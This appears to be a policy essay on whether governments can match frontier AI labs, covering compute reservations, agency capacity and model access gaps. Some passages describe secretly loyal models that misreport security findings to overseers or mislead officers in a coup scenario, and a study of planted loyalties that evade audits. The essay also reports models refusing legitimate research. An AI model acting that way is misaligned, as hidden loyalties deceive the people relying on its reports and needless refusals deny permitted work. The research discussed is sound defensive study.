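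Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint", Axios reported. Some evidence suggested otherwise. Earlier that month, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had described paying customers hitting usage limits and outages because Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand. The Next Web also reported that the company was considering a new funding round, partly to run Mythos at scale.

Both sides may have been right. A company that is short of chips can still serve 120 organisations well if it makes its other customers wait. But officials had no known guarantee that Anthropic would put the NSA ahead of anyone else.

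Anthropic guarantees capacity to its own researchers. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in an interview that the company has a level of compute for developing models that it "will not go below", even if customers suffer (Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). An agency without a guaranteed amount would compete for whatever was left.

The White House tried to protect the government's supply of computing power by keeping other companies from using Mythos, although they could have used it to find flaws in their own systems. If the government had reserved a fixed amount of capacity for itself, it could have dropped its objection about supply and argued only about security.

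### Ten thousand agents or fifty?

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how much the amount of computing can matter. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how an unreleased model proved in September that this can happen when a smooth force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, copies of the model that worked autonomously and sent each other messages. It finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

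If all 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, they did 880,000 agent-hours of work. An agency that could run only 50 agents at once would need 17,600 hours, or about two years, to do as much. The agents probably did less than that, because OpenAI moved some of them onto the problem partway through. But even if they did only half as much work, the agency would need a year, and by then the lab would probably have much better models.

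This comparison assumes that 50 agents can eventually do whatever 10,000 can. A small group might duplicate less work. But OpenAI had different groups try different approaches and then passed the most useful ideas between them, which would be harder with 50 agents.

The cost was small by government standards. OpenAI executives said it was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion across all the problems they tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work cost about $6.5 million, or $7.40 per agent-hour, though the unreleased model may cost more to run. Fifty agents working all year would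 cost about $3.2 million. Many agencies could pay for far more than 50 agents, but a lab would have to make thousands available at once.

OpenAI's agents also solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, so an agency with 50 agents could do the same work in about four days. But OpenAI didn't know in advance which problem its model could solve. It tried all the open Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard math questions, along with some easier ones, and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes only after it saw the Euler result. An agency with 50 agents would have had to choose one or two problems without knowing whether the model could solve them. Investigators with few agents and thousands of suspicious contracts would likewise have to guess which contracts to examine.

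### Jobs that need little computing power

Breaking into a single network can be very cheap. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest cost about $50. A real network might be harder, since nobody was defending this one and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also turned off the safeguards that normally block this kind of attack.

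The model version mattered greatly in this test. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An agency with plenty of chips but only GPT-5.6 Sol might have found nothing.

Some research is also fairly cheap. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the US government was considering it as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and a team of Mythos agents spent about 60 hours and $100,000 finding an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. For about the same price, Mythos improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Mythos found the improved attack in a week, but two researchers then spent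 nearly a month checking it, and buying more chips for the search wouldn't have sped up their work.

| Job | Computing used | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise AISI's hardest test network | One run of 15.4 hours (median) | $168 |
| Find the attack on HAWK | A team of agents for about 60 hours | About $100,000 |
| Solve the Euler problem | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours | Not public |
| Solve the Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 agents for up to 88 hours | About $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price |

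Fifty agents can also do a lot of routine defensive work. The internet company Cloudflare used roughly that many to search its code with Mythos, according to *Claude Mythos AI Built Working Exploits Across 50 Cloudflare Repos*. Each agent had a narrow task, and a separate agent tried to disprove every finding before it reached staff. Anthropic had committed $100 million in credits to organisations in Project Glasswing. Split equally among 120 organisations, that would be about $830,000 each, enough for eight projects the size of the HAWK attack.

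An agency needs a lot of computing power when it has to examine many systems or records, work quickly, or search without knowing where to look. To secure every federal network, for example, defenders have to look for every way in and check again whenever the software changes. Searching years of payment records for signs of bribery also takes a lot of computing power. An agency needs much less when it has one clear target and can easily recognise success, such as when it tests whether a particular network is secure. Studying a single contract also takes little computing power, though officials would find it harder to judge the answer.

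Some attacks need little computing power, which also helps lab insiders. An executive who wanted to break into one agency's network might use so few chips that nobody would notice the activity in the company's records.

### Government machines and the labs' fleets

The leading labs have far more computing power than the government's best-known supercomputers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it in speed on paper. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. These estimates are rough, and OpenAI's ranges from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

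The labs have grown a lot since then. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. If both companies' computing power grew as fast as their spending, each would have about five million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The true figures may be lower, because some of the money went on higher prices.

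Venado, at Los Alamos, has 2,560 AI chips, each about as fast as an H100. El Capitan, the much larger nuclear weapons computer at Lawrence Livermore, has about 44,000 chips of similar speed. Even at the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was about 40 times the size of El Capitan and 680 times the size of Venado. The government's total is larger than these two combined, because it has other machines, including secret ones at the intelligence agencies. But El Capitan is mainly used to simulate weapons, and much of its time isn't available for other work.

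The gap in spending is similar. In October, companies pledged $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 22 days in the third quarter.

The government doesn't need to own a comparable fleet of chips, however, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five American companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, own more than 70% of that computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

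An agency could rent from the same companies if the lab let its model run there. At the long-term prices Epoch AI cites for August 2025, 10,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times as many chips as Venado has, would cost between $114 million and $140 million a year. Spare capacity may be harder to find later, since Epoch AI thinks the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years.

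### Ways to secure capacity

Congress could require each lab to reserve a share of its computing power for government use. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, one percent of Anthropic's spending would be almost $400 million a year. At the estimated Navier–Stokes price, that would pay for about 6,000 agents working all year. In six days, they could do the 880,000 agent-hours of work that would take 50 agents two years. This estimate is rough because it combines one company's spending with another's prices, but it suggests that even a small share would make a big difference.

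Reserving a percentage of a lab's chips for the government would work better than reserving a fixed number. If a lab's fleet tripled in a year, a fixed reservation would shrink to a third of its original share. The percentage should apply to the whole fleet, including the chips the lab uses for research, or the lab could shrink the government's share by moving chips from customers to researchers. The lab could use the government's chips when agencies didn't need them, as long as it gave them back within minutes.

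Inspectors would need to know how the lab divided its chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes making such information public and having outside evaluators monitor it. The company estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, and safety work about 6% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026)). Similar figures for government use would show whether a lab was providing the compute it had reserved for the government.

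Congress shouldn't use training compute to decide which models the reservation covers. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but Kaplan says most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer. This figure includes the later stages of training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One commenter points out that Mythos and Fable could still have taken more. A guarantee that copied that threshold might therefore cover Mythos but miss other models that agencies would want.

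Another option is to give agencies priority only in emergencies. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud companies and others for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This would be cheap, since nobody would have to keep chips idle, and it would help after a major cyberattack. But access to chips wouldn't necessarily include access to a lab's newest model. The agreements would also do little if a lab's leaders gained power gradually, because officials might never see a reason to declare an emergency. Outside emergencies, priority-rated orders could help put agencies first in line, at least ahead of a lab's other customers.

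Agencies could also buy more computing time. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company-research site Sacra, so much extra capacity was available to a buyer willing to pay more. Even Congress could afford a useful amount. The $5.4 million that the Library of Congress requested for an AI platform would pay for about 80 agents working all year at the Navier–Stokes price. But agencies can't buy access to a model that a lab refuses to sell, even if they have the money.

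Public data centres would make the government less dependent on labs and cloud companies, but they take years to build. If a lab's fleet triples each year, a centre planned at 1% of the fleet's size will be about 0.1% of it when the centre opens two years later. Public centres make more sense for confidential investigations, which may need few chips but shouldn't depend on the company under investigation. For large jobs with the newest models, agencies would do better with a reserved share of each lab's fleet and a budget to pay for it.

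## Can governments make good use of the models once they have them?

Even if a lab gave an agency its best model and plenty of chips, the agency could still get little out of them. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines the term as a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows. In one study it cites, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

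A company also needs people who can pass new knowledge on to the colleagues who will use it. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a company could gain this ability just by hiring experts or consultants, because newcomers take a long time to learn how the organisation works. They studied companies, but the idea also applies to government offices, which face extra legal hurdles.

For a department to benefit from a model that is very good at finding software flaws, security officials have to approve the system and contracting officers have to agree terms with the lab. Whoever holds the department's code and network records has to let the model read them. Staff have to set it useful tasks and recognise false alarms, and someone needs the authority to take a payment system offline for repairs. Experience makes each step easier. For example, a team that approved last year's model already knows what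 to check in the new one.

A single mistake can keep agencies from making full use of good AI results. FEMA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they couldn't share an AI system's maps of disaster damage with some federal and state partners because they hadn't secured the data rights when they signed the contract (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026).

### Why agencies fall behind

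Forethought warned in 2025 that the US government was adopting AI more slowly than private companies. It blamed a shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems, disorganised data, burdensome legal requirements and a lack of rewards for officials who modernise. Forethought expected the gap to grow, because organisations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them adopt the next model. The government might then be unable to oversee companies that have better tools, or might adopt AI hastily after a crisis.

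Forethought mainly proposed paying technical staff more, letting agencies reuse each other's security approvals, and organising government data better. It also wanted AI experts outside government to be ready to join agencies at short notice. But it warned that the more officials rely on AI, the harder they may find it to oversee the companies that supply it.

GAO's April 2026 audit found many of the same problems. All five agencies it interviewed said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At CISA, which would be one of the main recipients under a guarantee, this shortage delayed the purchase of a system for spotting unusual network activity. Four of the agencies also weren't systematically recording what they learned from buying AI, though all four agreed to start.

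The government has also lost some of its recently hired AI experts. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the Biden administration recruited hundreds of people for AI work. Many had been in their jobs for less than a year when the Trump administration began cutting staff in early 2025, and new employees were the easiest to dismiss. Brookings couldn't determine how many left. Agencies advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time jobs that required them between the start of 2025 and April 2026.

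By June 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, was promoting recruitment methods that the Biden administration had also used (Newhouse 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). Its best-known programme, the US Tech Force, brings engineers into government for two years. The White House order of June 2026 gave OPM 60 days to expand the programme's hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The Pentagon recruits through a branch called War Force (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

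*Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that Tech Force had about 500 engineers across various agencies by mid-November. That was roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), though OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the programme was "going really well". Engineers can learn how an agency works in two years, but they take that knowledge with them when they leave. Brookings recommends that they work alongside permanent technical staff, who can preserve it.

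### Users, use cases and results

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the increase since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings puts it at 69%. They seem to use different totals for 2024, since Global Government Forum gives 1,757 uses and Brookings' percentage implies about 2,130.

The Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and more use, and also from NASA, whose list had grown more than twentyfold, to 425 uses. Some agencies also counted ordinary statistical programming languages as uses of AI. Of the projects whose stage Brookings could determine, nearly 60% were still pilots or earlier.

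These inventories are a poor guide to how well security agencies could use a frontier model, because the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to contribute and no agency has to list its national security uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Pentagon separately counted 378 AI uses as of February 2026. The report also found that the Pentagon's AI office had trouble staffing its responsible AI work.

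The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has far more users than one might expect from those 378 uses. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform by September 2026, after its launch in December 2025. About 500,000 of them, or one in six of the department's personnel, seemed to use AI almost every day. At the start of Trump's second term, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at all.

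Even these figures are uncertain. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports more weekly users than the total number of users another official gave that same week. The total may have been out of date, because the Pentagon had already announced 1.7 million users on 31 August.

The number of users also doesn't show what they achieved. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a person familiar with uses at OpenAI, who said that much of the military's work is routine paperwork in areas such as human resources, logistics and contracting. Officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Congress relies on these reports to oversee the Pentagon, so producing them faster is useful only if they are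 accurate.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, provides civilian agencies with a shared platform called USAi. Brookings credits USAi with giving agencies a common place to experiment, but that isn't yet evidence that the experiments have worked. There is better evidence of benefits from some older kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, which has helped shorten waits at airport security.

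The Mythos break-in to classified systems is still the most striking reported result from a frontier model. It suggests that a capable agency could learn a lot from such a model very quickly, though the benefit depends on how many of the exposed flaws the agency then fixes.

### What an agency could do in 30 days

Under the June order, the government could get a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, set a separate target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The table shows why preparation matters on either timetable.

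| Step | Agency starting from nothing | Agency that has prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Agree a contract | Up to two years, according to officials at Veterans Affairs | Uses an existing contract |
| Get security approval | Typically 18 to 24 months for a new research network, though Sandia took seven | Checks only the new version |
| Get data | Negotiates with each office that holds it | Has most of it, and can challenge refusals |
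| Find skilled staff | Up to 60 days just to submit a hiring plan at the Pentagon | Has a trained team |
| Act on results | Has to find someone with authority | Has agreed in advance who decides |

An agency that had made no preparations would have no time left to use the model. If Veterans Affairs had begun a two-year contracting process on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos, it would have finished in February 2028. Officials there told GAO that contract approval alone can take up to a year, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. A free preview might not need a purchase contract, but federal guidance still requires an official to authorise an AI system before an agency deploys it.

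Using an existing contract is faster, but another FEMA team that did this to meet its deadlines couldn't require the supplier to keep testing the system after the purchase. An agency preparing for frontier models would need to negotiate such terms before it knew exactly which model it would get.

Suppose a Pentagon office has prepared well. Its security staff take a week to check the new model. Another office refuses to share some data and takes the full seven days that the January memo allows to justify the refusal. The first office then gets the data, and its analysts spend a week trying the model on copies of real systems. If these steps happen one after another, nine days remain. If the office settles the data dispute during the security check, 16 days remain. The one-week periods for checking and trying the model are assumptions, and a serious problem could make either much longer.

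Nine days could still be very useful. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to compromise AISI's hardest test network, so one copy working at that speed could compromise 14 such networks in nine days. But the agency's staff would need more time to check its findings and repair the flaws.

The NSA was using Mythos within 12 days of Anthropic announcing it, which suggests that an expert agency can move quickly. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has added models more slowly. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Google's Gemini on the platform. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the platform.

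ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it, and then only for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Updates may be quicker now that the Pentagon has approved the service once. The January memo also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute.

### Should agencies get ready first?

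It might make sense for governments to spend money on staff, data and faster approvals before guaranteeing agencies the newest models. Otherwise, labs could reserve chips that agencies barely use, and officials under pressure to use the models could make mistakes. Many agencies already struggle to manage the AI they have. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems deployed by agencies lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing risks.

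The opposite view is that agencies learn to use AI mainly by using it. The Department of War's memo calls for "putting AI capabilities in operators' hands" and collecting feedback within days. The growth of GenAI.mil gives this view some support. Its launch was so abrupt that a senior army official and colleagues wondered whether the pop-up advertising it came from hackers, yet more than half the department's staff had used it within nine months. Several technologists who had expanded successful pilots also told Brookings that having a supervisor who gave them room to experiment was important.

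Cohen and Levinthal's research supports parts of both views. Organisations need relevant knowledge to use a new technology well, but they build much of that knowledge through practice. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, partly because it no longer knows enough to recognise what it is missing. Cohen and Levinthal also found that brief exposure isn't enough to build real skill. This is a good argument for continuing access, since an agency that loses a model after 30 days may have only just learned how to use it.

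AI agents reduce the need to wait, because they can do much of the technical preparation. In 2025 Forethought cited a plan for a GSA AI tool that would have required people to map every database by hand, possibly over several years. Agents can now do much of this work by reading old documentation, labelling data and writing the code that connects systems. Ordinary staff can also create agents easily. By April 2026, Pentagon staff had built 100,000 on GenAI.mil.

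AI agents will speed up the technical work, but they can't sign a contract for an agency, authorise themselves to enter a classified network or take responsibility for shutting down a payment system. Officials' decisions will therefore account for more of the remaining delay. Agencies should make as many of those decisions as possible before a new model arrives, and practise with models they can already buy. There is little reason to delay a guarantee until agencies have finished preparing, since labs could use any reserved chips left idle.

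### Could a small expert unit be enough?

A small team of skilled users could check what a lab's insiders are doing. The HAWK attack took one researcher working with AI agents, and METR's team inside Anthropic has six people. Those people already knew their fields well, so the government would need to choose its experts carefully. A unit of 30 engineers would be only 6% of the current Tech Force.

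Such a unit could have its own approved network, standing contracts with several labs and permission to use important data. It would need investigators, lawyers and engineers, including some permanent staff who knew how the agencies worked. Each time a lab updated its model, the unit could repeat its exercises to learn what had changed. It could then search seized records, trace suspicious payments or test a few critical systems without waiting for the rest of the government to adopt AI.

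The Pentagon already has a specialist team, the GenAI.mil Task Force, that helps others adopt AI. It has been streamlining work for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. A unit that investigated labs would do more of the work itself than the task force does, so it would depend less on how well other offices used AI.

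Giving the best models to a small unit would also save computing power. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department didn't have enough capacity to put AI into everything and should match models to tasks. Ordinary staff could use cheaper models for travel forms and routine reports, which would leave more frontier model capacity for the experts.

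A small unit would still need help from people elsewhere in government. Cohen and Levinthal warn against relying on a few experts to bring in outside knowledge, because the experts' colleagues need enough background to understand them. Relying on a few experts is especially risky when technology changes quickly and nobody knows which office will need a discovery. Prosecutors, for example, would have to understand the unit's evidence well enough to defend it in court.

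Repairs would be an even bigger problem. If the unit found a flaw in software used by 40 agencies, staff at all 40 might have to install a fix and check that nothing else had broken. CISA can issue binding cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies, which would give the unit's warnings some force. But each agency would need people who could do the repairs, and a lab insider with the same model could attack whichever agency was slowest to finish them.

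## Does access to the same model give a government the same power as the lab?

An agency could have a lab's best model, plenty of chips and well-trained staff, and still be weaker than the lab, because the lab made the model, knows where it fails and is already training the next one. How much that matters depends on why the government wants access. It needs far less to catch executives who break the law than to match everything their company can do.

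### Five sources of the gap

*Model access for third-parties* ranks five sources of an access gap by expected severity, and the table below follows that order. In the table, "non-release" includes release only to selected partners, and "fine-tuning" means training a finished model further on examples of a particular job. The essay excludes governments because, unlike outside researchers, they have leverage over labs, but a government agency could still face all five.

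The table compares a bare right to use a model from the first day of internal use with the illustrative clause, which adds terms on version, quantity and price.

| Source of the gap | Bare right of use | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | Closes it | Closes it |
| Delay | Closes it | Closes it, apart from up to 14 days of evaluation |
| Safeguards | Leaves it open | Removes any that don't also bind the lab's staff |
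| Price and usage limits | Leaves it open | Narrows it |
| Fine-tuning and similar techniques | Leaves it open | Provides the staff's tools, but no clear right to retrain the model |

Unreleased models were already a problem in late June 2026, when the public couldn't buy the most powerful ones at any price. One author put the chance that the current generation would be the last on general sale at about 10%. A commenter doubted even that, since labs need better products to keep their revenue growing. The author was more confident that labs would keep AI able to outdo human researchers to themselves until they had built something far beyond human ability.

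The author ranked safeguards lower for three reasons. Outside safety researchers didn't seem to be complaining about refusals. Labs may also impose safeguards on their own staff, because they worry about rogue employees and misbehaving models. And a lab that checks who its users are can relax safeguards for those it trusts. The author still thought safeguards could become one of the biggest obstacles within a year.

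Several commenters replied that this was already happening. One said safeguards against hacking had been "a huge issue" for research on keeping AI systems under control. A Forethought researcher had used Anthropic's Fable for about five days, mostly to review documents and think through arguments, and the model had blocked the work "reasonably often". Apollo had no access to Fable without its strict filters on AI research. A METR employee said always working under Fable's safeguards would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research.

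These are a few people's experiences soon after a release, and some of the refusals were probably mistakes that Anthropic could fix. But government investigators would do similar work when reading a lab's documents or studying its training methods.

Government experience supports both sides. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its requests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Defence agencies had a separate version, Claude Gov, with looser terms that even allowed offensive hacking. As the author predicted, a lab can relax its restrictions for users it trusts, but without a guarantee, the lab chooses those users.

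The author ranks fine-tuning last because labs already train their models thoroughly for their own work, and much of that skill should carry over to other jobs. It may carry over less well to policy or strategy, but the author doubts that fine-tuning would fix this and suggests that outsiders write tests of the abilities they need so that labs can train for them. This advice is reasonable for a research group but awkward for a security agency, because its most useful tests might contain classified data, and a test of skill at investigating AI companies would reveal the investigators' plans to the lab.

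### What insiders keep

Even if an agency has exactly the same weights as the lab's staff, with no extra safeguards, the lab still controls how it trains the next version. The Pentagon based much of its case against Anthropic on this point. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a filing in which the department warned that Anthropic could disable its technology or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" if it thought the military had crossed the company's red lines.

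Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model, and that the department could test models before deploying them, Axios reported. The government later backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its limits. Claude Gov scored requests for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the system couldn't block anything.

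A month later, the appeals court still found the Pentagon's fear reasonable, Huamani reports. Both courts could be right about the technology, because a lab can't reach a copy already running on a closed government network but does shape every copy before delivery. Testing each version helps only as far as the tests can detect the lab's changes.

The lab also knows more about the model's weaknesses. In January 2026 Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A hostile insider could use the same kind of knowledge to plan an attack. If internal tests had shown that the model often missed one kind of software flaw, the insider would know to look for that flaw in the systems of an agency that used the same model, because the agency had probably left it unrepaired.

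Insiders can also plan around the next model. They see its test results during training, before any government access right based on use begins, and can wait for an ability the government doesn't yet have. Senior leaders influence which projects get chips, so they could speed up the work that suits them. Forethought warns that once AI does the research, a small group could develop one model after another without involving anyone else. An agency might then have the model the lab had declared while the group used its successor.

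Finally, a lab can withdraw service from its own servers or withhold updates from a hosted copy. Even a customer that wants to leave may need the lab for a while. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon had barred other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Having several suppliers reduces this dependence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many others, and that they would never have a veto over it.

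### Models with hidden loyalties

A secretly loyal model serves someone's interests without its users knowing. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, it could be loyal to a lab executive, a foreign government or a corporation.

Access to a secretly loyal model could be worse than no access. An agency without a good model knows that it may have missed something, so it keeps looking. Suppose the agency uses a secretly loyal model to search its networks for flaws. The model reports 200 flaws and leaves out the one that its beneficiary plans to use. Staff repair the 200 and tell ministers that the networks are safe. The agency has also given the model permission to read its code and perhaps change it, which no outside attacker would have had.

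Advice from a secretly loyal model could do similar damage. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's military officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it so that it tells all the officers at once that a coup already has the military's support. A lab executive to whom the model was secretly loyal could do the same without hacking it.

Nobody has shown that a lab has built a secret loyalty into a model it sells. The closest public case is Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended. But researchers have built small examples on purpose. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model to favour one politician. The model encouraged users who expressed extreme views to act on them when doing so would help the politician,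 and otherwise behaved like an ordinary assistant.

The training worked in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions. The models almost never misbehaved when the conditions were absent or when the conversation concerned a different politician. Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five ways, as an auditor without access to their inner workings might. They found nothing when the auditor knew only that secret loyalties were possible, or when the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour but not whom it served.

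Knowing the beneficiary helped, because direct questions then exposed the loyalty in three to five of every 30 answers from the main models. The same models without the special training never gave such answers, so even three in 30 would be a strong clue. This is encouraging for a government worried about lab insiders, because it can start with a short list of suspects: the lab's founders and senior executives. However, the same questions exposed the loyalty in at most one answer in 30 when Lamerton and Roger had mixed the planted examples with much more ordinary training data.

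Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model could identify planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it also flagged more harmless ones. A right to use a model doesn't include access to its training data, so an agency would have only the method that mostly failed.

These were small models with a narrow loyalty, far weaker than anything a lab's leaders would use. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes it as an open question whether anyone can yet build a model that looks for its own opportunities to help someone. Inspecting the training data may also become less reliable, since a model can pick up traits from examples that look harmless.

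Checking with a rival lab's model partly addresses this problem, because that model is unlikely to share a loyalty to the first lab's chief executive. If an agency has both models search the same code, it can investigate any flaw that only one of them reports. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several companies and get their testing tools from different sources than the models they test.

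A second model gives only partial protection, even if it is as capable as the first. Someone could compromise both models, or tamper with the software that compares their outputs. The outputs would also differ for harmless reasons, so staff would spend much of their time on false alarms. But the executives would have to compromise a competitor's model as well as their own, and the competitor would have strong reasons to stop them.

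### The state's other powers

The state can make up for some of these disadvantages with its police, courts, armed forces, power to tax, and control over the chips and electricity a lab needs. Leicht argues that modern states have absorbed one powerful technology after another, from tanks to supercomputers. They failed to contain encryption because it was too elusive, but AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres, fragile investment and the government's goodwill.

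Officials might be able to stop a lab without its cooperation. Because Anthropic and OpenAI rent their chips, an order to a few cloud companies could shut down most of their work. A government with this power may need only enough AI to notice that something is wrong and respond in time.

Courts can also act quickly for the government in a crisis. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's action against Anthropic while the case continued, partly because judges didn't want to manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". But the protections that Anthropic won in the California ruling in August, which guard the public against the government, could also help a guilty executive delay officials.

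The state's control over chips is least useful against small computing jobs. Officials could stop an enormous research project by cutting off its data centres, but breaking into one network may take so little computing power that a stolen copy of the model could do it elsewhere. Shutting down a lab would also cut off any agency that used the lab's servers. Leicht describes a mutual dependence, in which the government needs the leading labs for its strategic advantage and for the stock market. A president might hesitate to shut down a lab because doing so would hurt both.

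### Three standards

"Parity" can refer to three different goals, and the guarantee does much better on some than on others.

No realistic guarantee would give a government equal output, meaning as much useful work from AI as the lab gets. If a lab reserved 1% of its computing power for the government, it would keep 99 times as much for itself and its customers. Agencies would also be slower than the lab to act on results. Access could still be very valuable. *Model access for third-parties* suggests that it might do more for outside organisations than ten times as many staff.

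The government also has more reason to match the computing power that a few insiders could use in secret than the lab's total, most of which goes to customers and ordinary research. If insiders could hide 1% of the lab's computing power from colleagues and inspectors, a government with its own 1% could roughly keep up. But 1% would be far too little if AI replaced most of the staff, because executives could then take half the lab's computing power with hardly anyone left to notice.

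Detecting wrongdoing takes much less AI, because an investigator doesn't need to be as good at hacking as the hacker. Payments, login records and electricity use can all expose the people responsible. Access to the lab's model would help investigators analyse such records, but they would still need inspectors, whistleblowers and legal powers to get them. Forethought also suggests setting up AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. This could give investigators their first tip, if insiders couldn't switch off the alerts.

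Surviving an attack means keeping enough of the state working to arrest the people responsible and repair the damage. The newest model matters a great deal for this because it can help the government find flaws before insiders do. Simpler precautions also matter a great deal, such as backup communications and a non-AI off switch for any autonomous weapons.

### A cyberattack from inside the lab

Suppose a lab's chief executive and three colleagues plan to break into the Treasury's payment system and a military communications network. They want to strike during a disputed presidential election, when the confusion would help an ally claim victory.

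Matching the plotters' output wouldn't protect the government. The plotters need to get into only two systems, which may take very few chips, while defenders have to check thousands. Even a government with ten times the plotters' computing power could miss the one flaw they found. AISI's tests of successive OpenAI models suggest that having the same version of the model would matter more than having the same number of copies.

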